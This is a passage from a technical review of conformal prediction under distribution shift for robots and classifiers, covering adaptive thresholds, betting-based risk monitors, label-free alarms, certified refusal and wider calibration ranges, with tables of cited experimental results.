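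An earlier method, AgACI, also combines several step sizes but gives old performance about as much weight as new. In simulations, AgACI and DtACI did equally well under smooth drift. In another simulation, the mean of the data jumped back and forth by small amounts, then by 20 times as much, then by small amounts again. AgACI was slow to take larger steps when the jumps grew and never reduced them when the jumps shrank, so its coverage errors stayed large in the last period. DtACI adjusted its steps both times. In stable conditions AgACI was slightly better, because DtACI never stops making small corrections.

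### Which old data to keep

The speed of a shift also determines which calibration data are still useful. After an abrupt shift, only the scores collected since the shift are valid, so the best response is to discard the earlier ones, which are now misleading. During a gradual shift, scores go out of date little by little, so no single cutoff separates the valid ones from the outdated ones. Keeping only the most recent scores makes the data more current but the threshold noisier.

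A sliding window is a simple compromise. In its simulations of abrupt shifts, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) combines ACI with windows of 250 or 100 cases, so the last score from before a shift drops out after that many steps. DriftOCP, the method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026), tests the incoming scores for a change and updates the calibration set when it finds one. For independent cases and a score trained on separate data, Liang, Ren and Chen prove that DriftOCP's total deviation from the target coverage is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee, for both abrupt shifts and smooth drift.

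After discarding its calibration data, a robot can keep the guarantee at a 5% target only by refusing every movement until it has 19 new calibration cases. Refused movements may not supply any of these cases.

Sometimes a better score removes much of the drift. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices and divided each forecast error by the forecast itself, which made errors in calm and turbulent markets comparable. Without this division, ACI's coverage swung much further from its 90% target.

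### Experiments with fast and slow shifts

In *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) compared gradual and rapid shifts directly. They simulated two models in sequence, where the first predicts an intermediate quantity and the second uses that prediction to forecast the final outcome. They increased the noise in one stage, either gradually or rapidly. Their method measures each stage's errors separately and accepts only intervals with strong evidence of sufficient coverage. The table gives coverage against a 90% target, with no updating.

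| Noisier stage | Method | Gradual shift | Rapid shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two-stage method | 84% | 80% |
| First | Standard conformal | 73% | 69% |
| Second | Two-stage method | 93% | 90% |
| Second | Standard conformal | 87% | 84% |

Coverage was three to four percentage points lower under the rapid shifts than under the gradual ones. But when the first stage became noisier, even the gradual shift left standard conformal prediction 17 points below its target, so a slow shift can still greatly reduce coverage if nobody updates the threshold. The standard intervals were also wider in the rapid test, so the calibration data must have differed, and speed may not explain the whole gap. The two-stage method did better partly because its intervals were 18–34% wider than the standard ones. A more sensitive setting gave no interval under the rapid shifts, which Zhang and colleagues treat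 as a signal to retrain.

In a simulation with sudden shifts, updating thresholds in larger steps slightly improved the coverage of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) but made its intervals extremely volatile. On US used-car prices, which rose steeply after the pandemic began in 2020, larger steps made coverage worse.

ACI did better on election data with several abrupt changes. Gibbs and Candès predicted vote totals for about 3,000 US counties in 2020 and processed the counties by time zone, from east to west. With a fixed α, coverage over the latest 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed, but with ACI it stayed near the 90% target.

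In the election test, each outcome arrived before the next prediction. Late outcomes do more harm after a jump than during a drift. If outcomes arrive 100 cases late in the normal example, the jump causes about 7 extra misses before ACI can react. Reports of those misses keep arriving after the threshold is high enough, so ACI raises it too far and becomes too cautious. Zhang and colleagues suspect that delay also explains DtACI's poor results on the car prices, which they forecast six months ahead. Its intervals were twice as wide as ACI's on average.

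### What an average over time allows

ACI guarantees the right average coverage over a long run, but many unsafe patterns of errors also meet that average. A rule that predicts "any force is possible" 95% of the time and "no force is possible" the other 5% has exactly 95% coverage but provides no information. Liang and colleagues point out more generally that correct average coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. ACI can also reach its average by swinging between thresholds that are too high and too low, so that the errors cancel.

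A quiet period can make a later cluster of failures worse. If forecast errors shrink to half their usual spread for a long time, ACI narrows its error bounds until 5% of cases miss again, at an αₜ of about 0.33. If a sudden fault then makes every case miss at any finite threshold, with γ = 0.005 it takes 69 misses in a row before αₜ falls below zero and the robot stops. From the normal starting value of 0.05, it would have taken 11. The long-run guarantee holds in both cases because the low miss rate during the quiet period offsets the later misses.

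ACI also raises its threshold only after a miss. A stricter target doesn't reduce the number of misses it needs to adapt. With a target of 0.1% and γ again set to a tenth of the target, the 25% growth in spread leads to about 10 extra misses instead of 7, over a few thousand cases. An operator may accept that if a miss means a crushed carton, but if it means a serious injury, the correction comes only after someone has been hurt.

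The method is safest where a miss is harmless. Yao and colleagues' robot could check each forecast of a pedestrian's position a moment later, and most misses involved no contact with anyone. The grocery arm has no such harmless feedback if it records an error only after making an unsafe movement.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

ACI needs an outcome after every case, but when a robot declines a movement, nobody finds out how much force it would have used. An engineer could update αₜ only after executed movements. The average error would then cover only those movements, which is the rate that matters to a person nearby. But a few misses close together can push αₜ below zero and stop the robot permanently, because it then executes nothing, no outcomes arrive, and αₜ never changes again. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies a related problem, controlling errors among selected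 cases only, and finds only long-run control for ACI and DtACI.

Counting every declined movement as "no failure" avoids the deadlock. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes rolling risk control as an extension of ACI to other bounded losses, though the paper itself uses the stream of losses to raise alarms. Rolling risk control could avoid the deadlock with the loss "executed and unsafe". Each refusal then counts as evidence of safety, even though its outcome is missing, and relaxes the threshold slightly until the robot acts again. If conditions have become so bad that every movement is unsafe, the robot settles into a cycle of refusing about 19 times, acting once and failing. Its joint rate of acting and failing is exactly 5%, even though all of its executed movements are unsafe.

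### Shifts that the robot causes

A robot can also change its surroundings by changing its own behaviour. Suppose a car keeps a calibrated distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. If the data show that a smaller distance is enough, the car passes closer and the pedestrian reacts, so the old forecast errors no longer describe the pedestrian's behaviour. Recalibrating gives a new distance, which changes the car's path and the pedestrian's reaction again. ACI's long-run bound covers this loop, as it covers any sequence of data, but the failures can still fall in the first runs after each update.

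A policy update is abrupt in time, but engineers can control its size. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use this to obtain a guarantee for every round of updates. In round j, the car drives many times with its current policy, and the engineers compute a radius qⱼ that contains the pedestrian's deviations from the forecast in at least 90% of runs. The next radius adds a margin for the pedestrian's reaction to the new policy:

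rⱼ₊₁ = qⱼ + κ|rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|.

The number κ limits how far the pedestrian's path can move, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius appears on both sides because it determines the new policy. When the radius is shrinking, the solution is

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ).

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first radius was a very cautious 8 metres, the radius calculated from the data was only 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. The radius shrank to about 1 metre by the fifth update.

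The correction mattered most in a simulation with a car and a pedestrian. Without it, the recalibrated radius contained the pedestrian's path in almost none of the runs during the early rounds, probably because the cautious first policy kept the car far away, where the pedestrian hardly reacted and the forecast errors were small. The resulting small radius then let the car come close. With the correction, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78. The quadcopter test was less informative about safety because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and no method had any.

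The method depends on knowing κ or an upper limit for it. It also assumes that small changes in the car's behaviour cause only small changes in the pedestrian's. A pedestrian who decides at the last moment not to cross breaks that assumption, since a slight acceleration by the car can change their whole path. The first radius must already be safe. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopter test, although the radius did settle there. Each round also has a 5% allowance for an unlucky calibration set, which adds up to 100% over 20 rounds, so the guarantee applies to each update separately and not to the whole series.

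*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams, where a new margin for one type of robot can change the paths of all the others. The method treats each mission as one case, because robots in the same mission influence each other, and adds a similar allowance for the effect of each new margin. A mission can count as a success if, for example, at least four of five robots stay within their limits. For 95% confidence that at most 5% of missions fail, each calibration batch needs at least 59 missions. Every further update needs a new batch, run with the margins in use at that time.

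## Can a system tell that its bound no longer holds?

A monitor can check whether the inputs have changed, whether the scores have changed, or whether the failure rate has exceeded its limit. Only the last check tests the bound itself, because the bound is a limit on the failure rate.

Inputs can change without affecting the scores, as with the repainted wall. Even when the scores do change, the median violation rate can stay within its limit, as it did under the milder shifts in the grocery-arm experiment.

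A bound can also fail while the inputs and scores stay the same. Suppose the gripper pads wear smooth and the arm presses harder, but the images, proposed movements and risk scores look the same as before. A monitor that reads only those three things can't distinguish worn pads from new ones without outcome labels, which record whether each executed movement was safe. A force sensor could label the arm's movements immediately, but a spacecraft in orbit has nothing comparable. Labels are unnecessary only when an output must be wrong whatever the outcome, as with the empty pose sets that partly exposed the satellite's bad calibration.

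### Betting against the bound

Timans and colleagues test whether the failure rate exceeds its limit with a method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler bets that it does, and a large profit counts as evidence that the gambler is right.

For the grocery arm, let zₜ be 1 if the t-th executed movement turns out to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis, which the gambler bets against, is that the risk stays within the limit ε at every step:

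E[zₜ, given everything seen before] ≤ ε for all t.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each outcome arrives, they choose a betting rate λₜ between 0 and 1/ε, using only past outcomes. After t movements, their wealth is

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)).

With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.84, each unsafe movement multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and each safe one multiplies it by 0.958, so it takes about 14 safe movements to offset the effect of one unsafe movement.

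The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability the engineer will accept. For δ = 0.05, the alarm level is 20.

If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 therefore has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts and however often the engineer looks. An ordinary 5% test repeated every day would eventually raise a false alarm. The betting test also allows the movements to depend on each other.

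The guarantee does not cover missed violations. Timans and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects a lasting violation, but the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that the system is safe. Betting in the opposite direction can certify safety, but only if the distribution never changes.

### How many labels does detection take?

Suppose the violation rate among executed movements rises from 5% to 9%, close to the rate the grocery arm reached at noise strength 0.25. If the gambler knew the new rate p, the best bet would be λ = (p − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)) = 0.84. The logarithm of the wealth would then grow on average by

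p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) = 0.0138

per movement. It has to reach log 20, which is 3.00, and 3.00/0.0138 is about 218. The true average is nearer 235, because the last violation usually carries the wealth past 20. The time varies a lot, and in about one case in ten it is more than twice the average.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates, always with δ = 0.05 and the best possible bet.

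| Limit | New rate | Labelled movements before the alarm | Unsafe movements among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 3,100 | 185 |
| 5% | 9% | 235 | 21 |
| 5% | 20% | 25 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 12,400 | 22 |

Like an adaptive threshold, this monitor can react only after failures have happened, usually several. Labelling only a sample delays it further. If an inspector checks a random tenth of the movements, collecting 235 labels takes 2,350 movements, about 210 of them unsafe.

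The first row also implies that an alarm can be correct even without a shift. About 40% of thresholds set from 375 decisions have a true error rate slightly above 5% even when nothing changes, and a monitor with its limit at exactly 5% will eventually detect this. An engineer who reads the alarm as proof of a shift will then look for a change that never happened. Someone who cares only about large violations can set the limit somewhat higher.

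### Betting without knowing the new rate

In practice the gambler has to estimate the new rate from past outcomes. Timans and colleagues use

λₜ = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far. They set the rate to zero when m is below ε and cap it at 0.5/ε. Even with a perfect estimate of 9%, this formula bets only 0.48, and the average delay rises to about 270 movements.

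A long safe history delays detection further. Suppose the arm has executed 1,000 movements with a violation rate of 2.7%, and the rate then rises to 9%. The overall mean takes about 575 more movements to reach 5%, and until then the gambler hardly bets. A mean over the latest 200 movements reaches 5% after about 73. Using a window to choose the bets doesn't affect the guarantee, since a bet may depend on past outcomes in any way.

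Timans and colleagues ran the test on four kinds of change, with a risk limit of 10% and δ = 0.1. They compared it with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the running average of the losses passes the limit. In each experiment, they monitored many candidate thresholds at once and repeated the run 50 times. In the table, one label arrives per step, and delays count from when the true risk passed the limit.

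| Change | Window | Betting test, mean delay | Running average, mean delay | Thresholds where the running average gave too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch to unfamiliar images | none | 91 | 104 | 0% |
| Unfamiliar images added in steps | 50 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite photographs over five years | 365 | 239 | 137 | 3% |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | 50 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

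The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these runs. The running average was usually faster, but partly because it raised alarms too early. The 91 steps in the first row mostly reflect a rule that no monitor could raise an alarm in the first 100 steps. Gradual changes took longer to detect because the risk was barely above the limit at first. Without a window, the mean delay for the turbine was 1,416 steps.

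Checking ten cases per step cut the delay for the stepwise change from 349 steps to 176. But this used about 1,760 labels instead of 349, so it helps only when labels are plentiful and time is short.

### Alarms without labels

When labels are missing or late, engineers can still watch the scores. A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

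If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, p falls below α with a probability of at most α. One low p-value means little, so the SafeContract toolkit, which Gupta used to compare robot policies, adds them up with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ − α),

where uₜ is 1 if the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds when S passes a level h. With α = 0.05, each unusual score adds 0.95 and every other score subtracts 0.05. The sum never falls below zero, so a long calm period doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

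Gupta gives no value for h, and the choice matters because this version subtracts exactly the normal rate of unusual scores. In normal conditions the sum therefore has no tendency to fall, and it eventually reaches any level by chance. With h = 4 and independent cases, the alarm sounds after about 90 cases on average if the share of unusual scores rises to 9%, and after about 400 if nothing changes. Subtracting 0.07 instead of 0.05 lengthens the average time to a false alarm to roughly 1,200 cases and the detection delay to about 140.

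These alarms detect unusual scores, but an unusual score may have little to do with failure. The ACT policy failed in 38% of Gupta's unmonitored episodes, and its movements looked physically normal in most of those failures, so an alarm on speed would have been of little use.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several label-free alarms on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story. Each alarm was set to sound in at most 5% of unshifted streams. When the questions came from a new domain, the best alarms based on confidence or unfamiliar inputs detected 97–99% of the shifts, usually within about 20 cases. When only the frequencies of the correct answers changed, the same alarms detected at most 1% of the shifts, because each question still looked familiar. A test on the frequencies of the *predicted* answers detected 95–99%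 of these shifts after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% of 50 unshifted streams for one model and 10% for the other, though the excess over 5% could be due to chance.

Detecting more shifts did not mean that more of them were dangerous. Almost all streams exceeded a 10% error limit when exam questions came from a new domain, but hardly any did under the milder change in answer frequencies, even when the system ignored the alarm.

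### The same false-alarm limit, very different protection

Most label-free alarms, like the failure detectors calibrated on successful rollouts, have a limit only on false alarms, and the share of failures they catch varies widely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* sets thresholds for eight scores at the same 85% level, using only normal runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables. The uncertainty of a model that predicts the next camera images caught 95% of the failures, the error of a network that compresses and reconstructs the images caught 46%, and a measure of how smoothly the robot moved caught 25%, about the same as random numbers. The test had only seven normal runs and nine failures, so these figures are rough. Some scores also exceeded the 15% false-alarm limit.

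*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses an alarm of this kind to steer a robot away from unfamiliar situations. The robot has a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. Several smaller networks make the same prediction, and strong disagreement among them suggests that training never covered the situation. The system marks a situation as out-of-distribution when this disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold. A safety filter treats these situations as failures and hands control to a fallback policy when the robot is about to enter one.

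To set the threshold, the method takes a high percentile of the disagreement within each normal run and ranks the runs in the usual way. A new normal run then stays mostly below the threshold with a chosen probability. This calculation uses no data from unfamiliar situations. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues calibrated five uncertainty scores on the same normal data, and the filters built on them detected between 56% and 97% of the truly unsafe states. The filter using their own score detected 95%, but only 43% after they raised its threshold by 0.3.

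They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known dangers and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, with a cruder uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

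The cruder score had the lowest failure rate, but largely because the arm often ran out of time. Of the attempts the arm finished, 25% failed with the cruder score and 22% with the better one.

### Refusing when the evidence is too thin

Some systems refuse to act when their data can't support a bound. A system that always refuses has no violations, so a violation rate means little without the share of cases in which the system acts.

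Saeed and colleagues' system, for example, answers a question only if its risk score is below a threshold that Learn then Test has certified with 90% confidence. They tested each of three training runs on nine shifted datasets and counted how many of the 27 tests had an error rate among answered questions above the target.

| Method | Target | Small model: answered | Small model: over target | Larger model: answered | Larger model: over target |
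|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5% | 0.0% | 0 of 27 | 1.4% | 0 of 27 |
| Full method | 10% | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| Certified threshold on the top option's probability | 10% | 43.4% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets, answering when one option remains | 10% | 53.6% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 9 of 27 |

The perfect record at the 5% target comes from answering almost no questions, and Saeed and colleagues call it vacuous. Certifying a 5% error rate with 90% confidence requires at least 45 calibration questions answered without error. Their procedure also starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails. In one run, it stopped before reaching a threshold that would have passed.

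Refusal also depends on whether the score reflects the problem. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong, but the full method still answered about 60% of the questions.

In *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the operator sets a maximum error rate α among answered questions and a minimum share β of questions that the system must answer. The procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or refuses to certify any. It assigns infinite risk to a threshold at which the system answers nothing, so such a threshold can never be certified.

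The procedure uses labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. It reweights the old cases to match the new inputs and computes an upper confidence limit for the risk at each threshold. It uses the new cases to compute a lower confidence limit for the share of questions answered, which doesn't require labels. If it refuses, it reports either that no threshold demonstrably answers enough questions, or that some do but none of those is demonstrably accurate enough.

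The amount of data required depends on how close β is to the largest share that the system could answer at error rate α. Halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the data required. If β is above that share, more data can't help, and the operator has to improve the model or relax a requirement.

Liu and colleagues found no violations among the certificates in 1,024 simulated settings. The procedure certified 583 settings with the exact weights and 8 with weights estimated from data, as in practice. They also tried to certify a question-answering system moving from Wikipedia articles to news stories, but the procedure did not certify it. A later analysis suggested that the required share could not be reached at any setting they tested.

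These certificates assume that only the mix of inputs changes and that the weights are constant within groups fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues constructed shifts that broke the assumption about groups, and the procedure then issued false certificates without warning. Worn gripper pads would break the assumption that only the mix of inputs changes, so an arm with a valid-looking certificate would still need a monitor that checks outcomes.

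### What the fallback has to provide

Conformal risk control usually counts a refusal as zero loss, but what follows a refusal can also cause harm:

P(harm) = P(executed and unsafe) + P(refused) × P(fallback unsafe, given refused).

Suppose the fallback fails in 5% of the cases it receives. If the grocery arm refuses 22% of its decisions, the fallback adds 1.1 percentage points of harm. If a shift raises refusals to 50%, the fallback adds 2.5 points, and probably more, because the refused cases tend to be the hard ones. The damaged walking robots, which declined nearly half of their missions, would have depended heavily on a fallback.

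The fallback also has to take over while it can still prevent the failure. Seo and colleagues estimate how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from now on, and their filter intervenes shortly before even the safest actions would fail. This requires the robot to start in a safe, familiar situation and meet no unknown disturbances. Their fallback was also trained inside the same world model whose predictions the alarm flags as unreliable. Stopping may need no model, and an arm can safely stop above a table, but a drone in flight can't simply switch off its motors.

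If robots fall back on human help, the people helping need enough time and attention to handle the refusals after a shift, when many robots may call at once. Someone also has to collect new outcomes to recalibrate and to check whether conditions have returned to normal. A fallback that only halts the robot doesn't produce these outcomes.

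## Does calibrating over a wider range of conditions solve the problem?

Alarms and threshold updates respond to a shift after it has begun. An engineer can also prepare for a shift by calibrating under a wider range of conditions than the robot is likely to meet. Singh and colleagues recommend this for the noise that made their bound fail. If the arm will run with noise of σ = 0.05 to 0.15, they advise calibrating with σ = 0.05 to 0.20.

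Their experiments did not test this advice. Every calibration set covered noise strengths from 0.02 to 0.20, and the noise curve starts at 0.20, so it has no separate violation rates for 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. A direct test would be to set one threshold from strengths up to 0.15 and another from strengths up to 0.20, then compare their violation rates at each strength the arm will encounter.

The published curve gives some indirect support for calibrating over a wider range. The violation rate passed its 5% target just above σ = 0.20, so an arm that stays well inside the calibrated range is probably safer than one at its edge. How much safer depends on how the engineer combines the data from different strengths.

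### Three ways to combine conditions

Suppose a model forecasts the peak force of each movement, and its errors are normally distributed with mean 0. Their standard deviation is 1.0 newton at noise strength σ = 0.05, 1.2 at 0.10, 1.4 at 0.15 and 1.6 at 0.20. The score is the absolute error, and the target is 5%. The engineer has plenty of calibration data, split equally among the four noise strengths. The arm executes a movement if the forecast plus the threshold is below the force limit.

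The engineer can pool all the data and compute one threshold, or compute a separate threshold for each of the four noise strengths. With separate thresholds, the engineer can either always use the largest or use the one that matches the current noise. The table gives the share of movements whose true force differs from the forecast by more than the threshold. The last column assumes that the gap between forecast and limit is spread evenly between 0 and 10 newtons.

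| Design | Threshold (newtons) | Errors at σ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2.62 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Largest of the four | 3.14 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 69% |
| Matched to current noise | 1.96 to 3.14 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 75% |

**Pooling** protects only the mix of conditions in the calibration set. If condition k supplies a share πₖ of the calibration cases and has error rate eₖ, the guarantee is

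π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … ≤ α.

No term in the sum can be negative, so a single condition's error rate is at most α/πₖ. With four equally common strengths and α = 5%, the error rate at any one of them could be as high as 20%.

The three strengths that the arm will use supply three quarters of the calibration cases, so by the same formula their average error rate is at most 5%/0.75, or 6.7%. Calibrating on those three alone would have guaranteed 5%. Adding the fourth strength therefore weakens the formal guarantee for the intended range, unless the engineer knows that the fourth is at least as risky as the others. The 5% limit then still holds, because the average over the other three can't exceed the overall average.

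In the example, stronger noise is riskier, so widening the calibration range helps. Pooling only the first three strengths gives a threshold of 2.39 newtons and an error rate of 8.7% at σ = 0.15. Adding σ = 0.20 to the pool lowers the average error rate over those three strengths from 5% to 3.3%, but an arm that always runs at 0.15 still has an error rate of 6.1%, above the 5% target. Using the largest of the separate thresholds for the first three strengths, 2.74 newtons, would keep all three within 5%, and it is only slightly higher than the widened pooled threshold.

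Using the **largest threshold** keeps the error rate at or below α in every tested condition, because each condition's own threshold does so and raising a threshold cannot increase errors. The same limit holds for any mix of these conditions, as it did for tasks, and the robot doesn't have to identify which condition it is in. With a risk score like the grocery arm's, where the robot acts on low scores, the cautious choice is the lowest threshold instead.

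**A matched threshold** gives the same protection without the extra caution at low noise, as Mondrian calibration does for tasks. In the example, it lets the arm execute about as many movements as pooling does. But the robot has to identify the condition correctly. If it applies the threshold for 0.05 noise when the noise is 0.20, the error rate is 22%.

### Combining sets instead of thresholds

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, extend the worst-condition approach to cases where each source of data has its own model and score. For example, a hospital might have patient records from several sites and not know which site a new record comes from. Their method computes a prediction set for each source and takes the union of these sets.

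The union contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α because it includes the set for whichever source the new case comes from, and that set alone contains the true outcome with at least that probability. The guarantee holds with finite calibration data and for any mix of the sources.

The union can be large. If one source's outcomes are more spread out, the union may equal that source's set, which is unnecessarily wide for the others. If the sources tend to produce different outcomes, the union has to include each source's set and can be much larger than any one of them.

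Yang and Jin make these sets smaller by learning one score for all sources. For a given input, the score of a possible outcome is a weighted sum of its probabilities under the different sources, and the sources that are hardest to cover get the most weight. They prove that, with the ideal weights, this gives the smallest set with the required coverage for every source. In practice the weights have to be estimated, but the union step preserves the coverage guarantee even if the estimates are poor. In tests that included satellite images and medical data, the sets were much smaller than unions built from separate scores, and often close in size to a set for one source.

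### Conditions that nobody tested

None of the three designs guarantees anything at σ = 0.25. If the standard deviation there is 1.8 newtons, the pooled threshold gives an error rate of 14.5% and the largest threshold gives 8.1%. The matched design has no threshold for that strength.

A threshold may also fail at untested noise strengths inside the range. The arm could vibrate badly at 0.12, for example, and data from 0.10 and 0.15 might not show it. An engineer can cover such gaps by assuming that risk is monotonic, meaning that the share of scores above any given threshold never falls as σ increases. Under that assumption, a threshold that is valid at 0.20 is also valid at every lower strength.

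This assumption also suggests a simpler method than the one in *BOKBO*. If risk never falls as noise increases, the engineer can collect all the calibration data at the strongest expected noise and skip the weaker levels. The published violation rates rise at every step from 0.20 to 0.30, but they are for one threshold, averaged over objects, and don't cover the lower strengths where the method would apply. The assumption can also fail for other disturbances. In Sharma and Dutta's experiment on food photographs, blur raised coverage for one classifier and lowered it for another.

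When several disturbances vary at once, calibration can almost never sample cases where all of them are large. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) describes a robot policy calibrated on small camera displacements, with rotations drawn evenly from −1 to 1 degree and translations from −1 to 1 millimetre. The score is the largest change the displacement causes in the robot's actions, excluding the gripper's. If the camera has three rotations and three translations, all six exceed half their limit, in either direction, in only 1.6% of draws. A 5% bound could hold even if the policy failed in all of these cases, and a camera knocked into such a position would stay there, so the policy could keep failing.

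Other methods replace monotonicity with an assumption about similarity. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) assumes covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of inputs may differ. For each new case, its method finds the source with the most training data near that input, then computes a threshold from that source's calibration cases, giving nearby cases the most weight.

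This can extend protection to new populations whose inputs occur in proportions that no mixture of the sources could produce. The guarantee is approximate and requires at least one source to have data in each region where new inputs fall. Worn gripper pads would break the covariate-shift assumption.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots entering a new environment. It sets limits on how far the robot's motion may differ from its model's prediction, using calibration data from places that look similar. In simulations of a simple vehicle, its safety and performance were comparable to those of methods calibrated in the new environment. But the approach depends on similar-looking surfaces behaving alike, so it could fail on clear ice that looks like wet asphalt.

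### What widening did for a failure detector

*SAFECAST* measures the effect of widening a real detector's calibration set. It starts from *SAFE*, a detector that computes its scores from a VLA policy's internal features. In simulation, the team added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, then ran the unchanged policy again. A language model wrote three paraphrases for each task, such as "grab the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". On a real Franka arm, the team also introduced cluttered backgrounds, new objects and combinations of visual and verbal changes.

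The team could use these perturbed rollouts to train the score, to calibrate its threshold, or both. They then tested the detectors on further shifts, including some that the added rollouts barely covered, such as different lighting and starting positions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over target levels α from 0.1 to 0.9. A score of 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms.

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
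|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Original *SAFE* | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Wider calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Wider training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Widening the calibration set alone raised F1 by 0.004 to 0.04. Most of the improvement came from training the score on perturbed rollouts. After that, widening the calibration set as well made almost no difference in three settings and lowered F1 from 0.58 to 0.54 for π0 on the real arm.

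In that setting, every detector did worse than a rule that always predicts failure. The rule scores 0.73 because about 58% of the test rollouts failed, so most of its alarms are correct and it catches every failure. It would be useless in practice because the robot could never finish a task, but the comparison shows how many failures the detectors missed.

The averages also don't show that wider calibration alone lowered F1 in all four settings at α = 0.02 and 0.05, the strict values an operator would be likely to choose. For OpenVLA at α = 0.02, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

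This drop occurs because the threshold comes from successful rollouts, and successes in cluttered scenes tend to have higher scores. Including them raises the threshold, which prevents some false alarms but lets more failures through. For π0 in simulation at α = 0.05, the published curves imply that false alarms fell from about 20% to about 12%, while missed failures rose from almost none to about 11%. The false-alarm rate was still more than twice its target.

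Small calibration sets add to the problem on the real arm. The calibration set for π0 contained 14 successes under ordinary conditions and 9 under perturbed ones. A 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 19 successes, so the 14 from ordinary conditions were too few even without a shift.

More variety did not by itself improve the detectors. In further simulations, the team added passive sentences, instructions containing a negation, and changes in lighting and table texture. Detectors trained and calibrated on these larger pools generally had lower F1 scores than detectors that used only distracting objects and paraphrases. Because the team changed training and calibration together, we can't tell from these runs which one caused the decline.

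*SAFECAST* presents wider calibration as an empirical improvement that does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts. This is correct because the pooled guarantee covers only the mix of ordinary and perturbed rollouts in the calibration set, and the test rollouts had a different mix and included new kinds of change.

### Generating data for the current condition

A matched threshold needs calibration data for the conditions the robot is operating in, but engineers can't record every traffic density or level of visibility in advance. Rahaman and colleagues generate the missing data with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data.

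In the simulation, a car shares a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. The car briefly watches the others and uses their average sideways speed to label the current condition. The diffusion model then generates synthetic forecast errors typical of that speed. The car computes a threshold from these errors, adds a margin for the diffusion model's inaccuracy, and plans a path that avoids every position the others might reach.

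The margin is necessary because synthetic errors are not exchangeable with real ones. Generating more synthetic errors makes the threshold more stable but can't correct a mistake in the diffusion model. The margin therefore comes from robust conformal prediction, with a radius large enough to cover the remaining mismatch between synthetic and real errors.

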